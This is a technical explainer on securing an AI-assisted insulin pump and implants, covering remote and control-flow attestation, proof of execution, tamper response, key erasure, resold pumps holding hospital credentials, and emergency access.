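The device stores these records in ordinary memory, and the server collects them later. Malware can delete or alter a record, but it can't forge one without K, and the server can detect missing or invalid records. If the example pump measures itself hourly and connects once a day, the server collects 24 records each time. Each record takes about 72 bytes, so a month offline requires about 52 KB of storage.

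Collection takes almost no time because the pump has already done the calculations. On a 1 GHz board with 10 MB of memory to measure, it took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 285.6 milliseconds for a measurement on demand. Each measurement still takes the pump just as long. Carpent and colleagues suggest scheduling measurements around urgent tasks, which is easy in a pump with five minutes between doses.

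The schedule needs a clock that software can't change. Otherwise, malware could stay through the 14:00 measurement, delete the record, set the clock back to 13:55 and leave. The pump would then take a clean measurement and label it 14:00.

ERASMUS can use a secret key to choose each interval between measurements at random, so that malware can't learn the schedule. But if the intervals vary from 30 to 90 minutes, malware that enters just after a measurement and stays for ten minutes always escapes detection. If they vary evenly from 0 to 120 minutes, the average is still an hour, but the pump's next measurement catches that malware one time in twelve.

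More frequent measurements can catch shorter malware visits, but catching very brief ones would take most of the processor's time. At VRASED's speed, measuring 16 KB every ten minutes would use 0.3% of that time and catch any malware that stays for ten minutes. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) considers malware that needs only a million processor cycles, or an eighth of a second at 8 MHz. Measuring 4 KB takes 3.6 million cycles. To catch all such malware, the device would have to start each measurement within a million cycles of finishing the last, which would leave less than 22% of the processor's time for its real work.

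### Recording the last change instead

This gap is generally called TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon address it with RATA, a circuit that records when program memory last changed. Malware has to write to program memory to install itself there, and again to erase itself, so RATA records a change even if the malware was present only briefly.

One version of RATA stores the time from a secure clock. Another needs no clock and stores the verifier's challenge instead. Suppose the server numbers its challenges and the pump installs an approved update just before challenge 501. The circuit stores 501. At challenges 502 and 503, the pump still reports 501, which shows that program memory has not changed since. That night, malware rewrites program memory and then restores every byte. At challenge 504, the circuit replaces 501 with 504, so the server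 detects the unauthorised change even though the memory is correct again.

The pump has to authenticate each challenge. Otherwise, malware could restore the program and then send 501 again, and the circuit would store the old number.

RATA also makes most reports faster, because the device can authenticate the 32-byte record of the last change instead of measuring all its program memory again. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) reports about 50 milliseconds for 8 KB of program memory, compared with 1 second for VRASED. The version of RATA without a clock adds 57 look-up tables and 27 registers to VRASED.

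RATA treats every restart as a change, because someone who rewrites the memory through a cable has to restart the chip. In an insulin pump, changing the battery would look the same as reprogramming the pump. The server could compare the restart with the pump's battery log, but a thief could change the battery while reprogramming the pump. RATA also doesn't monitor working memory, so it misses an attack that changes a dose setting there without changing the program. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a small motor controller whose code almost never changes, if the manufacturer can get the circuit built into a chip.

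### Reference values over many years

A verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements for as long as the device is in use. Suppose the manufacturer has released 3 bootloaders, 10 operating systems and 20 dosing applications. If the verifier checked only the final register value, it might need 600 reference values, one per combination. If it also reads the log, it needs 33 hashes and a list of which versions belong together. The pump's signed manifests already contain much of that list, so the release process can send each new manifest to the verifier automatically.

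Birkholz and colleagues allow a reference value to be a range or a set as well as a single number, which suits a model that adapts to its patient. For example, the verifier can require an exact hash for the base weights but accept any correction factor from 25 to 100 mg/dL.

Removing old values is harder than adding new ones. If the manufacturer withdraws version 6 on the day it releases version 7, every pump that was offline that day will fail its next check. A better verifier would distinguish between current, outdated, vulnerable and unknown software, so that the hospital can treat a late update differently from an unrecognised program.

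The model supplier has to report each new hash to whoever runs the verifier, and someone has to take over the list of hashes if either company closes. A common file format would make that easier. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes one, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in early 2026.

A matching hash shows only that the pump has a file on the list. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. It recommends publishing software in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without being detected. Few manufacturers would publish a proprietary dosing model, but they could log its hash with the hash of its clinical test report. A manufacturer that secretly sent a different model to some patients would then risk discovery, because those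 pumps would report a hash that isn't in the log.

### Offline pumps and false alarms

A pump may fail to send a report because malware is blocking reports or because the patient is on a long flight. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking many devices at once. Some treat a device that doesn't answer in time as compromised, while others classify it separately as unresponsive. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), notes that in a hospital it isn't enough to assume that a silent device is compromised and disregard its information.

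For a pump, the separate category is clearly better. The hospital's screen could show "last passed nine days ago", and staff could phone the patient after a set period. ERASMUS is useful because the pump can deliver the missing records when it reconnects.

False alarms are a problem even with a very reliable system. If a million pumps report daily and one report in 10,000 fails because of a software bug or a missing reference value, the manufacturer gets 100 false alarms a day. If ten pumps are actually compromised, more than 90% of that day's alarms are still false. The Trusted Computing Group raises the same concern about AI data centres, where a single wrong result could lead an operator to condemn hardware worth millions. It concludes that operators can act on failures with confidence only if nearly all of them reflect real problems.

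### Battery use

Attestation should use little energy if the device reports rarely. With Infineon's Trust M, a signature and a secure session together use about 41 millijoules. One report a day would use about 15 joules a year, or 0.04% of the energy in the implant battery that Strydis and colleagues assume. Hourly reports would use 0.9% a year. The radio and the memory measurements also use energy, so hourly measurements with one daily upload are a sensible compromise.

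### What the reports reveal about the patient

If the pump signs every report with the same key, anyone who collects reports can recognise the pump and, in effect, the patient. Two clinics could find out that they treat the same person, and someone who intercepted reports at several places could track the patient's movements. The contents of the reports are sensitive too. An attacker can use the software version to choose which flaws to try, and a correction factor of 46 mg/dL is medical information. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a report that reveals that a device is a blood pressure monitor.

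The pump should therefore authenticate the verifier before sending anything, and encrypt the report. In the passport model, the verifier can also leave the serial number and measurements out of the verdict, so a relying party learns only that the pump passed and when. The verdict would need a key that changes regularly, because a permanent key would identify the pump just as its serial number would.

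Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) hides the device's identity from the verifier as well. An issuer checks each pump once and gives it a credential. The pump can then prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which one, so the verifier learns only that the report came from a genuine pump. An IETF draft maps this scheme onto the roles in RFC 9334.

Anonymous reports are unsuitable for ordinary care, because the hospital has to know whose pump failed its check. But a regulator counting the pumps that still run a recalled version doesn't need patients' identities, and could get that count through direct anonymous attestation. The scheme would have to prevent one pump from being counted many times, for example by having each pump derive a new pseudonym from its credential every day. The regulator could then spot duplicates within a day but couldn't follow a pump from one day to the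 next.

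## Can a device prove what its software did?

A hospital's server may receive the correct hash of every program in the pump while the pump is doing something its manufacturer never intended. The hash is computed from the stored code, so it stays the same if an attacker makes that code run in the wrong order or on altered data.

### Attacks that leave the code unchanged

*Tiny-CFA* (2020) gives an example based on an open-source syringe pump. One function reads a command from the network into a small area of working memory. The program then checks the dose before running the motor. While the function runs, working memory also holds its return address, which is where the processor should continue afterwards. The function doesn't check the command's length, so an attacker can send one that runs past the end of its area and overwrites the return address, which is called a buffer overflow. If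 the new address points to the code that runs the motor, the pump skips the dose check and may deliver an overdose.

Attackers can also chain many such jumps. In return-oriented programming, they string together short runs of instructions from the legitimate program, each ending in a return, to do something new.

Other attacks change only data, so every instruction still runs in a permitted order. Suppose the example pump's motor controller has delivered 2.9 units in the past hour, and the main processor requests another 0.4. The motor controller should refuse, because the total would be 3.3 units, which is over the hourly limit. But if an attacker has used a memory flaw to overwrite the hourly total with zero, the motor controller does the check correctly with the false total and delivers the dose.

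### Recording the path

Control-flow attestation adds a record of the order in which the parts of a program ran. It divides the program into blocks, which are sequences of instructions with no jump in the middle.

1. The verifier works out in advance which blocks may follow which.
2. It sends the device a nonce and names the part of the program it wants to check.
3. As the program runs, a protected recorder adds the number of each block to a running hash: H(new) = H(H(old), block number).
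4. At the end, the root of trust signs the final hash together with the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the final hash with those of the permitted paths.

We can see how this detects the skipped check by using the toy hash from the previous section, which joins two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. In this example, block 11 reads the command, block 22 checks the dose, block 33 runs the motor and block 44 refuses the dose.

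| Path | Running hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 22, 33 | 11, 55, 4 | Permitted: the pump checked the dose and delivered it |
| 11, 22, 44 | 11, 55, 15 | Permitted: the pump checked the dose and refused it |
| 11, 33 | 11, 66 | Matches no permitted path |

Loops complicate this. If a motor takes one step per pass through a loop, every possible dose gives a different final hash. The usual solution is to hash a single pass separately and report that hash with the number of passes.

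### The syringe pump experiment

In *C-FLAT*, Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) introduced control-flow attestation and tested it on the same open-source syringe pump. They moved the pump's software to a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer whose processor has a TEE, and rewrote every jump in the program so that it first called a recorder inside the TEE. The program had 13,000 instructions and 332 possible transitions between blocks of code.

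They then built three attacks, at least one of which used a memory flaw they had planted themselves:

- A return-oriented attack moved the syringe when nobody had requested a dose. The final hash matched no permitted path.
- Another attack overwrote the variable that held the amount of liquid. The path was a permitted one, but the loop count gave the amount the pump had actually dispensed.
- The last attack altered the table that matches electrical signals to keys, so the pump acted as if someone had pressed a key. The loop count showed which key the program had registered.

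C-FLAT's evidence exposed all three attacks, but to detect the attacks on data, the verifier also had to know what dose someone had ordered, or that nobody had pressed the key. Detecting the wrong amount also depended on this program running a loop longer for a larger dose. A processor that sent the amount to a separate motor chip would follow the same path for any dose. Abera and colleagues excluded attacks that don't affect the path from their scope, and *LO-FAT* (2017), a version that does the recording in hardware, has the same gap.

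The recording added 1.2 seconds to a 0.5 ml dose and 4.8 seconds to a 2 ml dose. A medical syringe pump might take an hour to deliver either dose, so the delay would be at most 0.13% of the delivery time. The evidence was at most 1,527 bytes long. In a second trial, on a temperature controller for a soldering iron, recording added 237 microseconds to each pass through the control calculation. That controller used PID, the same type of algorithm as the MiniMed 780G, so recording the path of a conventional dosing algorithm seems to add little delay. However, a Raspberry Pi is much faster than the chip in a typical pump.

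### From a single hash to a full log

A single hash is compact, but the verifier has to know the hash of every permitted path. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. Abera and colleagues found the valid paths by running the program on sample inputs, which is practical for a syringe pump. In a larger program, the sample inputs could miss a rare but legitimate path, such as an error routine, and the verifier would then treat it as an attack.

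Most recent designs therefore send the list of jumps itself. The verifier follows the list through a map of the program and keeps its own record of where each function should return. If a function returns to the motor line instead of the safety check, the verifier detects the mismatch and can locate it in the list. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes a tool, SABRE, that uses such evidence to find the instruction that corrupted the return address. For two common kinds of memory error, SABRE also writes a patch automatically, without the source code. A pump manufacturer would still have to test that patch before signing it.

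Some designs also log every input the program reads. The verifier can then replay the whole run and detect attacks that change only data, but the log is longer.

### Getting the log out of a compromised device

Malware that controls the pump can block a log that would expose it. The manufacturer can tell from the missing log that something is wrong, but not which flaw the attacker used. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) solved this by building on GAROTA, a design by Aliaj and colleagues that ensures trusted code runs no matter what the malware does.

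In ACFA, a circuit beside the processor records each jump the program makes in a log that software can't alter. The circuit forces the trusted code to run whenever the log is full, a timer expires, the program ends or the chip restarts. The trusted code computes a MAC over the program and the log, sends everything to the server, and keeps control of the processor until the server replies. If the server approves, the program resumes. Otherwise, the trusted code takes an action that the manufacturer chose in advance, such as installing new software, erasing memory or shutting the device down.

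When this was tested on a program with a deliberate buffer overflow, the server found the illegal jump in the second report and shut the device down. For an insulin pump, reinstalling the last approved software would be better than shutting it down.

ACFA added 275 look-up tables and 202 registers to an MSP430 processor, about 18.7% more hardware, and raised its power use by 1.6%. One run of the syringe pump program produced 3.6 KB of log, which the device sent in nine reports when it had 0.5 KB of log storage. A complete exchange with the server took 656 to 768 milliseconds, depending on how much code the device had to measure. Nine exchanges would hold up the program for about six seconds. That delay is tolerable between insulin doses, but not in a nerve stimulator that times its pulses on the same processor.

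The strict version of ACFA waits indefinitely for the server. Caulfield and colleagues argue that it is unclear why anyone would want to keep a compromised program available, but a pump that has lost its network connection is usually not compromised, and its user still needs insulin. A medical device would need the version they describe that resumes after a time limit, although this also lets malware keep running if it can block the network.

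Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026) shortened the waiting with CARAMEL, a design presented in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*. It gives the root of trust its own communication port and divides the log into two halves, so the program can fill one half while the circuit sends the other. They compared CARAMEL with ACFA on four programs, including one for a medical syringe pump, over a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip.

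| Design | Log memory | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% |

If both halves fill up before the server answers, CARAMEL stops the program just as ACFA does.

ACFA and CARAMEL both need a modified processor, which a pump maker can't buy off the shelf. *TRACES* (2024) guarantees delivery and repair on an ordinary Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller with TrustZone-M, although it also pauses the program while it waits. *RunPBA* (2025) reduces the overhead with features that commercial processors already have. These two look like better starting points for a product that has to go on sale in the next few years.

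### Tying a result to the code that produced it

Often the hospital only needs to know whether one number is genuine, rather than the whole path the software took. Ordinary attestation can show that the pump has the right program for reading the glucose sensor, but malware could still send a reading that the program never produced.

A proof of execution closes that gap. The verifier sends a nonce and names a function. The root of trust protects the function's code and data, runs it from its first instruction to its last, and then signs

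Sign(H(code), nonce, output)

If anything interferes on the way, the device produces no signature. The function can read the sensor directly, so the proof covers the reading from the moment the pump digitises it.

Early versions guaranteed this by forbidding all interruptions while the function ran. That conflicts with a medical device's deadlines, because an alarm or a motor command may have to run within milliseconds. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presented a design called PEARTS that allows interruptions and reports them.

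Whenever another task interrupts the function, the TEE locks the function's memory and the peripherals it uses, such as the sensor connection, and records the time. If the other task tries to use something locked, the TEE records the attempt but allows it, because the task may be urgent. The signed report includes these attempts and the timing of every switch. The verifier rejects the output if anything interfered or if a pause was too long for the job.

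PEARTS ran alongside an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices, on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33. A syringe pump program took 12.8% longer with one task on the system and 17.9% longer with eight. The logs were 84 to 184 bytes, depending on how often interrupts occurred. Switching to an interrupt took at most 119 processor cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds, which is negligible even for a nerve stimulator.

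PEARTS doesn't protect the function from its own flaws. If the sensor program contains a buffer overflow, an attacker can exploit it and still obtain a valid proof, so Joia Neto and colleagues suggest combining their method with control-flow attestation. PEARTS also leaves scheduling to FreeRTOS, so a compromised operating system could keep the function from ever running. The hospital's only evidence would be the missing proof.

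### What a device can prove about a neural network

Recording the path reveals little about a neural network. A typical network does the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever its weights are, so a pump's software would follow almost the same path with the wrong weights as with the right ones. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards path recording for programs that run partly on a graphics processor, where large networks usually run, but the same difficulty would arise there.

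A proof of execution is more useful because it can cover the weights. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) builds such a proof for small microcontrollers. The proof shows that a particular device took its input from the intended sensor, ran the intended code with the intended weights, and produced the reported output.

The main difficulty was memory, because the TEE on such a chip has tens of kilobytes and even compact networks need far more. If the network's code ran inside the TEE, a bug in it could also expose the keys stored there. VECODI instead runs the network in ordinary memory, which the TEE locks against all other software. The network's code has fewer rights than the TEE's code, so a bug in it can't expose the keys.

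On a commercial development board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each run of the network. One run therefore took about 1.2 seconds, which is easily fast enough for a pump that doses every five minutes. VECODI needed 95.64% less trusted code than earlier designs that put the network's software in the TEE. The demonstration classified camera images, so nobody yet has comparable figures for a dosing model in a pump.

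VECODI also lets the model's owner limit how many times a device may run the network, to stop people from copying the model by querying it repeatedly. A pump shouldn't use this feature for dosing, because the pump would stop treating the patient when it reached the limit.

The proof assumes that the network's code is correct, and it does not cover physical attacks. It also does not show whether the output was a good decision. If the sensor has drifted or the training data were poor, the pump can still produce a valid proof for a wrong dose. Only clinical testing can show that the model's doses are right, and the proof then shows that the pump is running the tested model.

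A simpler way to check the model's arithmetic would be for the pump to send its readings and proposed doses to the manufacturer, whose server could run the same model on the same inputs and compare the results. If the model uses whole-number arithmetic, as many small devices do, the two should match exactly. Malware could defeat this check by inventing readings that fit the false doses, so the pump would still need a proof of execution for the routine that reads the sensor, though that routine is much smaller than the model. VECODI has a privacy advantage, since its verifier doesn't need the raw input, but a diabetes clinic normally sees the glucose readings anyway.

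### What to attest in the example pump

| Part | Evidence worth collecting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dose check in the motor controller | Full log of the path, with the dose and the hourly total | Very few branches, and skipping the check could kill the patient |
| Routine that reads the glucose sensor | Proof of execution | Short, and every later calculation depends on it |
| Dosing model | Proof of execution that covers the weights, or recalculation on a server | The path is nearly the same for any weights |
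| Radio software and operating system | Hash of the stored code | Too many possible paths and interruptions |

The dose check would produce little data. If it makes 40 jumps and each takes 4 bytes to record, as in ACFA, the log would be 160 bytes per dose, or 46 KB a day. Logging the whole delivery program would produce 3.6 KB per dose, or about 1 MB a day, and sending that by radio would use much more of the battery.

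The log should include the dose and the hourly total so that a server can detect the attack that overwrites the total with zero. The path alone would look normal, but a server that adds up the earlier doses would get 2.9 units and detect that the motor controller had used the wrong total.

Checking the reports on a server is affordable. In the ACFA experiment, a desktop computer checked a report in about 2 milliseconds. If a million pumps each gave 288 doses a day and sent nine reports per dose, checking them would keep about 60 desktop processors busy. The manufacturer would probably spend more on maintaining an accurate map of permitted paths for every software version, and on investigating the alarms when the map is wrong, than on the computing.

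This evidence arrives after the event. If a server detects at 14:40 that the pump skipped a check at 14:35, the pump has already delivered the insulin. *SoK* (2024), a survey of protections for running software, describes these methods as a last line of defence, and a pump maker should focus on prevention first. Some processors can block a return to the wrong address as it happens, and in a program as small as the dose check, the manufacturer can realistically prove that no buffer overflow exists. The log can then show that one of those protections has failed. It could also reveal an attack on one pump before the attacker reaches the others.

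The measurements come from a small group of researchers, and De Oliveira Nunes is an author of ACFA, CARAMEL, PEARTS and VECODI. The tests ran sample programs on development boards or programmable chips. Before relying on any of these designs, a manufacturer would need its own measurements of a complete pump with the radio, alarms and dosing software all running.

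## What happens when a device detects tampering while treating a patient?

Remote attestation and signed logs depend on keys that an intruder might extract by opening the device. Many security chips therefore destroy their keys when they detect an intrusion. That works well in a payment terminal, because the shop can replace it the next day. A medical device may need the same keys to deliver the next dose, and a faulty sensor may trigger their destruction when nobody has tampered with the device.

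### Seals, sensors and reactions

Tamper evidence means leaving a visible trace. A numbered seal tears when someone opens the case, and a hard, opaque resin over the circuit board shows drill marks. Neither needs power, but someone has to check for the damage. The example pump's user could check a seal at every insulin change, although few users could spot a good counterfeit. A surgeon can inspect an implant's casing before the operation, but nobody can inspect it once it is inside the patient.

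Tamper detection relies on sensors, most of which need electricity.

| Sensor | What it detects | Power while the device is off |
|---|---|---|
| Case switch | Someone opening the case | Needed to react at once |
| Conductive mesh | Drilling or cutting | Needed to react at once |
| Light sensor | Light entering an opened case or chip package | Needed |
| Voltage and clock sensors | Fault injection | Not needed, since no program is running |
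| Temperature sensor | Heating, or cooling that preserves memory contents | Needed if a battery-backed memory holds keys |

A conductive mesh is a maze of thin wires wrapped around the circuit board or laid over the chip. A monitoring circuit sends a changing signal through the mesh, and a drill that cuts a wire or joins two alters the signal. The temperature sensor detects cooling, which an attacker can use to preserve the contents of working memory. Those contents normally disappear soon after the power goes off, but cooling can make them last for minutes, long enough to read a key.

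Payment terminals commonly keep the mesh monitor and the key memory running on a small battery. Cutting the mesh or removing the battery erases the key. A monitor that draws 1 microamp uses about 9 milliamp-hours a year, so a 100 mAh cell could in principle power it for a decade. But the key is also lost when the battery runs down, which is a problem for an implant. A designer can avoid the battery by using the mesh as a PUF, so that the chip derives its key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key, even when the power is off.

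Tamper response is what a device does after it detects tampering. For example, AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) describes a circuit that monitors a chip's debugging port and can erase a key in battery-backed memory. The device maker can connect more sensors to the same circuit. FIPS 140-3 requires immediate erasure at its higher security levels, but the device maker still has to decide what the rest of the device does next.

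### How to destroy a key

Zeroisation has to erase every copy of a secret, including temporary ones. In the example pump, the main processor holds copies of the channel keys it uses to command the secure element, so erasing only the secure element's keys would leave those copies intact.

Encryption lets a device erase a lot of data quickly. Suppose the pump's flash memory holds 64 MB of glucose history, dose records and Wi-Fi credentials. The pump encrypts each file with its own key, then encrypts those file keys with a single 32-byte wrapping key inside the secure element. Destroying the wrapping key makes all 64 MB unreadable.

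NIST calls this cryptographic erase in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines on erasing storage media, and says it typically takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting the files would take longer and might miss some of them, because flash chips spread their writes over spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach.

Cryptographic erase fails if the pump ever stored the data unencrypted, or if another copy of the key exists. The draft warns against trusting the method on devices with backed-up keys unless the organisation is confident in how it protected the backups. The final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out that September. According to NIST (2025), it bases key erasure on the zeroisation rules in the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. A key backup would let a pump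 manufacturer undo an erasure triggered by a false alarm, but it would also make the erasure incomplete.

One-time-programmable memory is harder to erase. Each bit is a tiny fuse that the chip can blow but never restore, so software can't overwrite a key with zeros. The chip has to blow all the remaining fuses until every bit reads 1. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up*, a post by a company that works on open-source security chips, explains the practical problems:

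- Blowing fuses takes a lot of charge, so the chip has to do it one word at a time.
- A power failure partway through can leave some secrets intact.
- A small fraction of fuses never blow, because of manufacturing variations.

ZeroRISC's design gives each erasable region a 64-bit marker and permanently sets that marker before erasing the region. If the power fails before the erase finishes, the chip treats the region as unusable even though part of the secret is still there. The chip accepts the marker as set when enough of its bits have changed, for example 90%. The design never erases the region that records the chip's life-cycle stage, because the chip would be unusable without that record.

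A few fuses that fail to blow do little harm. A random 256-bit key has about 128 unblown fuses. If a tenth of those failed to blow, an attacker would learn about 13 bits of the key and still have to guess more than 240.

Blowing fuses is permanent, which is the greater drawback for a medical device. If the pump's identity depends on a fused secret, a false alarm ruins the chip, whereas a clinic could load a new key into rewritable memory. The tamper response should therefore erase only rewritable keys, and the pump should blow its fuses only at disposal.

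Confirming the erasure also takes care. The chip can read the memory back, count the blown fuses, or try to use the key and report that the attempt failed. Microchip's *Zeroization of Fabric NVM* describes a chip family that applies repeated erase and program pulses until the memory is in a verifiable state with no usable remnants. Confirming erasure from a remote server is harder, because a pump that has destroyed its signing key can't sign a statement saying so. For a planned erasure, the pump could destroy everything else first, sign a final report, and erase the signing key last. The manufacturer would then revoke the pump's certificate in case that last step failed.

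### Second-hand pumps with hospital passwords

Planned erasure often doesn't happen. In Rapid7's *Security Implications from Improper De-acquisition of Medical Infusion Pumps* (2023), Heiland and McGuire examined 13 hospital infusion pumps from resale sites such as eBay. Eight still held Wi-Fi keys, and one held a username and password for Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage staff accounts. The researchers looked up the network names in a public database and found that all of them were still in use at US medical organisations.

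The researchers didn't try the passwords but consider them likely to be valid, because changing a shared Wi-Fi key means reconfiguring every device on the network, so hospitals tend to keep the old one. Thirteen pumps are too few to estimate a rate for the whole resale market, but the result shows that ordinary buyers can get such credentials. Reading them took equipment worth a few hundred dollars at most.

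The three models that Heiland and McGuire describe in detail show why a hospital might fail to erase a pump even if it tried. Baxter's Sigma Spectrum kept one copy of the Wi-Fi key in the pump and another in a detachable battery module, which sellers also offered separately. To erase both copies, staff have to clear the pump, then attach the module and wait for the blank settings to transfer. Only customers with a support contract could get BD's instructions for erasing the Alaris 8015. The researchers found no single procedure for erasing all the critical data on the Hospira Plum A+, a product line that had changed owners twice.

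The Record quotes the view that manufacturers should provide a simple, documented way to erase a device and that hospitals should make sure someone uses it. Leased pumps also need a contract that specifies who erases them.

A secure element would have helped these hospitals, because one command could have made every stored password unreadable. Separate network credentials for each pump would have helped even if nobody had run that command, because the hospital could have revoked a sold pump's access without affecting the others.

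### Shut down, fall back or carry on

Erasing keys during treatment can do more harm than the theft it prevents. An insulin pump user has no long-acting insulin, so if delivery stops, dangerous illness can begin within hours. An implant that erases the keys it uses to authenticate a hospital's programmer may keep working but reject the emergency team's commands.

A device maker has four broad choices.

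| Response | Example pump | Implant that is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Prevents an overdose, but the user soon needs insulin from a pen | Stops treatment until surgery, which could kill someone who depends on a pacemaker |
| Fixed basic programme without the AI | Steady background insulin, plus manual doses | Steady pacing or stimulation that a clinician chose earlier |
| Normal treatment with alarms | Best glucose control if the alarm is false, but the model may be compromised | Treatment continues, and the patient feels a vibration or gets a message |
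| Loss of remote functions only | No new settings or software by radio; dosing continues | The same, until a clinician checks the implant in person |

For the example pump, the basic programme looks like the best response to strong evidence of tampering. Suppose the user needs about 1 unit of background insulin an hour and the clinician has set the programme at 0.8. The pump then delivers 19.2 units a day, whereas a compromised main processor could make it deliver 72 within the hourly limit. The rate is set below the user's need because a fixed programme can't react to falling glucose, and somewhat high glucose for a day is safer than low glucose overnight. The user has to check glucose by finger-prick, and can cover meals with the manual dose button wired to the motor controller.

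The motor controller has to store and run this programme itself, because the intruder may have changed the main processor. Medtronic's brain stimulator already uses a similar fallback when the patient pauses its adaptive mode.

Full shutdown makes sense when nobody is wearing the pump or when the motor delivers more insulin than the motor controller ordered. In the second case, no software limit can be relied on, and an overdose is the more urgent danger.

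An implant that detects tampering usually needs only to disable its remote functions and alert the patient. Nobody can open the casing without surgery, so a tamper alarm from inside a patient is almost certainly false. The keys are at much greater risk before implantation and after removal. A manufacturer could therefore arm the full tamper response in the factory, have the surgical team switch the implant to the milder response with a signed command, and require the hospital to erase any removed implant.

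### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 100,000 devices run all year and each has one false trigger per million hours, which sounds very reliable. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

100,000 × 8,760 / 1,000,000 = 876 false triggers a year

or more than two a day. If every trigger erases keys, these are 876 false erasures. For one patient with an implant that lasts ten years, the chance of at least one is about 8.4%, or one in 12.

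Real attacks on devices in use are probably much rarer. If intruders tampered with five of the 100,000 devices each year while patients were using them, and the sensors detected all five, only about one alarm in 176 would be real. The manufacturer should choose the response mainly for its effect on the other 175 patients. For most of them, a day on a basic programme is an inconvenience, but an operation to replace an implant is much more serious.

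Better sensors would help, but their reliability is hard to prove. To keep a fleet of 100,000 devices below one false erasure a year, the manufacturer needs fewer than one false trigger per 876 million device-hours. Testing 1,000 devices for a year covers only 8.76 million device-hours. Even if that test produces no false triggers, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three per 8.76 million device-hours, which could still mean 300 false erasures a year across the fleet.

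Requiring two sensors to agree before erasure reduces false erasures across the fleet from 876 a year to about nine, if each sensor has one false trigger per million hours and 1% of those triggers have a cause that sets off both sensors. For example, dropping the pump on a stone floor can crack the mesh and open the case switch together. If the triggers were independent, two would coincide within the same minute only about once in 34,000 years across the whole fleet. However, requiring agreement also lets an attacker succeed by defeating only one of the two sensors.

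### Triggering erasure on purpose

An attacker who wants to harm a patient may not need the keys. If the pump stops when it detects tampering, the attacker can stop it by heating it, chilling it, disturbing its power supply or forcing the case open. Each of these attacks requires access to the individual pump, and someone with that access could also smash it. Automatic shutdown still makes the attack easier to hide, because the damage looks like an ordinary fault.

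Remote triggers are much more dangerous because they can affect every pump at once. If the main processor can order an erasure, malware that spreads through a flaw in the radio software can disable 100,000 pumps in an afternoon. Erasing keys after ten wrong passwords has a similar weakness, because anyone in radio range can send them. An attacker could also try to erase a battery-backed key by running the battery down. Similarly, an implant that consults another device about every incoming request lets an attacker drain its battery by sending requests (Denning, Fu and Kohno, 2008, *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*).

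The sensors in the example pump should therefore connect directly to the secure element and the motor controller, so that the main processor cannot fake their signals. Wrong passwords should cause a delay. A planned erasure should require holding down a button on the pump, and the motor controller should block it while the pump is delivering insulin.

Remotely wiping a stolen pump is useful, but anyone who stole the manufacturer's key for that command could wipe every pump the manufacturer had sold. The command should therefore destroy the patient's stored data without affecting dosing. If the pump also has a safe basic programme, an attacker gains much less by triggering the tamper response.

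### Emergency access to implants

Emergency staff can disconnect the example pump and give insulin or glucose another way, but they can't do this with an implant. Denning and colleagues describe an implanted defibrillator, which doctors have to disable by radio before emergency surgery so that it doesn't shock the patient unnecessarily, at a hospital that may never have treated the patient before. But if the implant accepts commands from any commercial programmer, it will also accept them from one that an attacker stole from a hospital or bought on eBay.

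Researchers have debated this conflict since at least 2008, when *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* argued for balancing security and privacy against safety and usefulness. In their review *Balancing Security and Safety*, James, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) argue that priorities should reverse in an emergency, because delayed access may then be a greater immediate risk than unauthorised use.

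Some proposals have the patient carry the key on a card or medical bracelet, but Denning and colleagues object that the patient may lose, damage or forget it. In *Security that is Meant to be Skin Deep* (2010), Schechter proposed tattooing the key on the patient's skin in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The patient can't leave a tattoo behind, but burns could destroy it, and staff need to know it exists and have the right lamp. Changing a leaked key means another tattoo, and some patients will refuse to be tattooed on principle.

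The body can also supply a key. The implant and a programmer touching the patient both measure the heartbeat and derive the same key from its irregular timing. Denning and colleagues point out that cameras can measure some of the body's signals from a distance. The method also poses a medical problem because a patient in cardiac arrest has no normal heartbeat to measure.

Hospitals could instead hold emergency credentials that override the normal rules, which security engineers call break-glass access. The device logs each use for later review. James and colleagues object that people make mistakes with credentials they rarely use, especially under stress, and that a credential may leak during an implant's long life. If every hospital had the same credential, a single leak would expose every patient.

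Asking the patient's doctor or the manufacturer for a code avoids the shared secret, but it fails if the patient is abroad and nobody answers, or if the network is down. Another proposal relaxes the rules automatically when the implant detects an emergency from its location or the patient's condition, but James and colleagues warn that these signals are often ambiguous during a real emergency.

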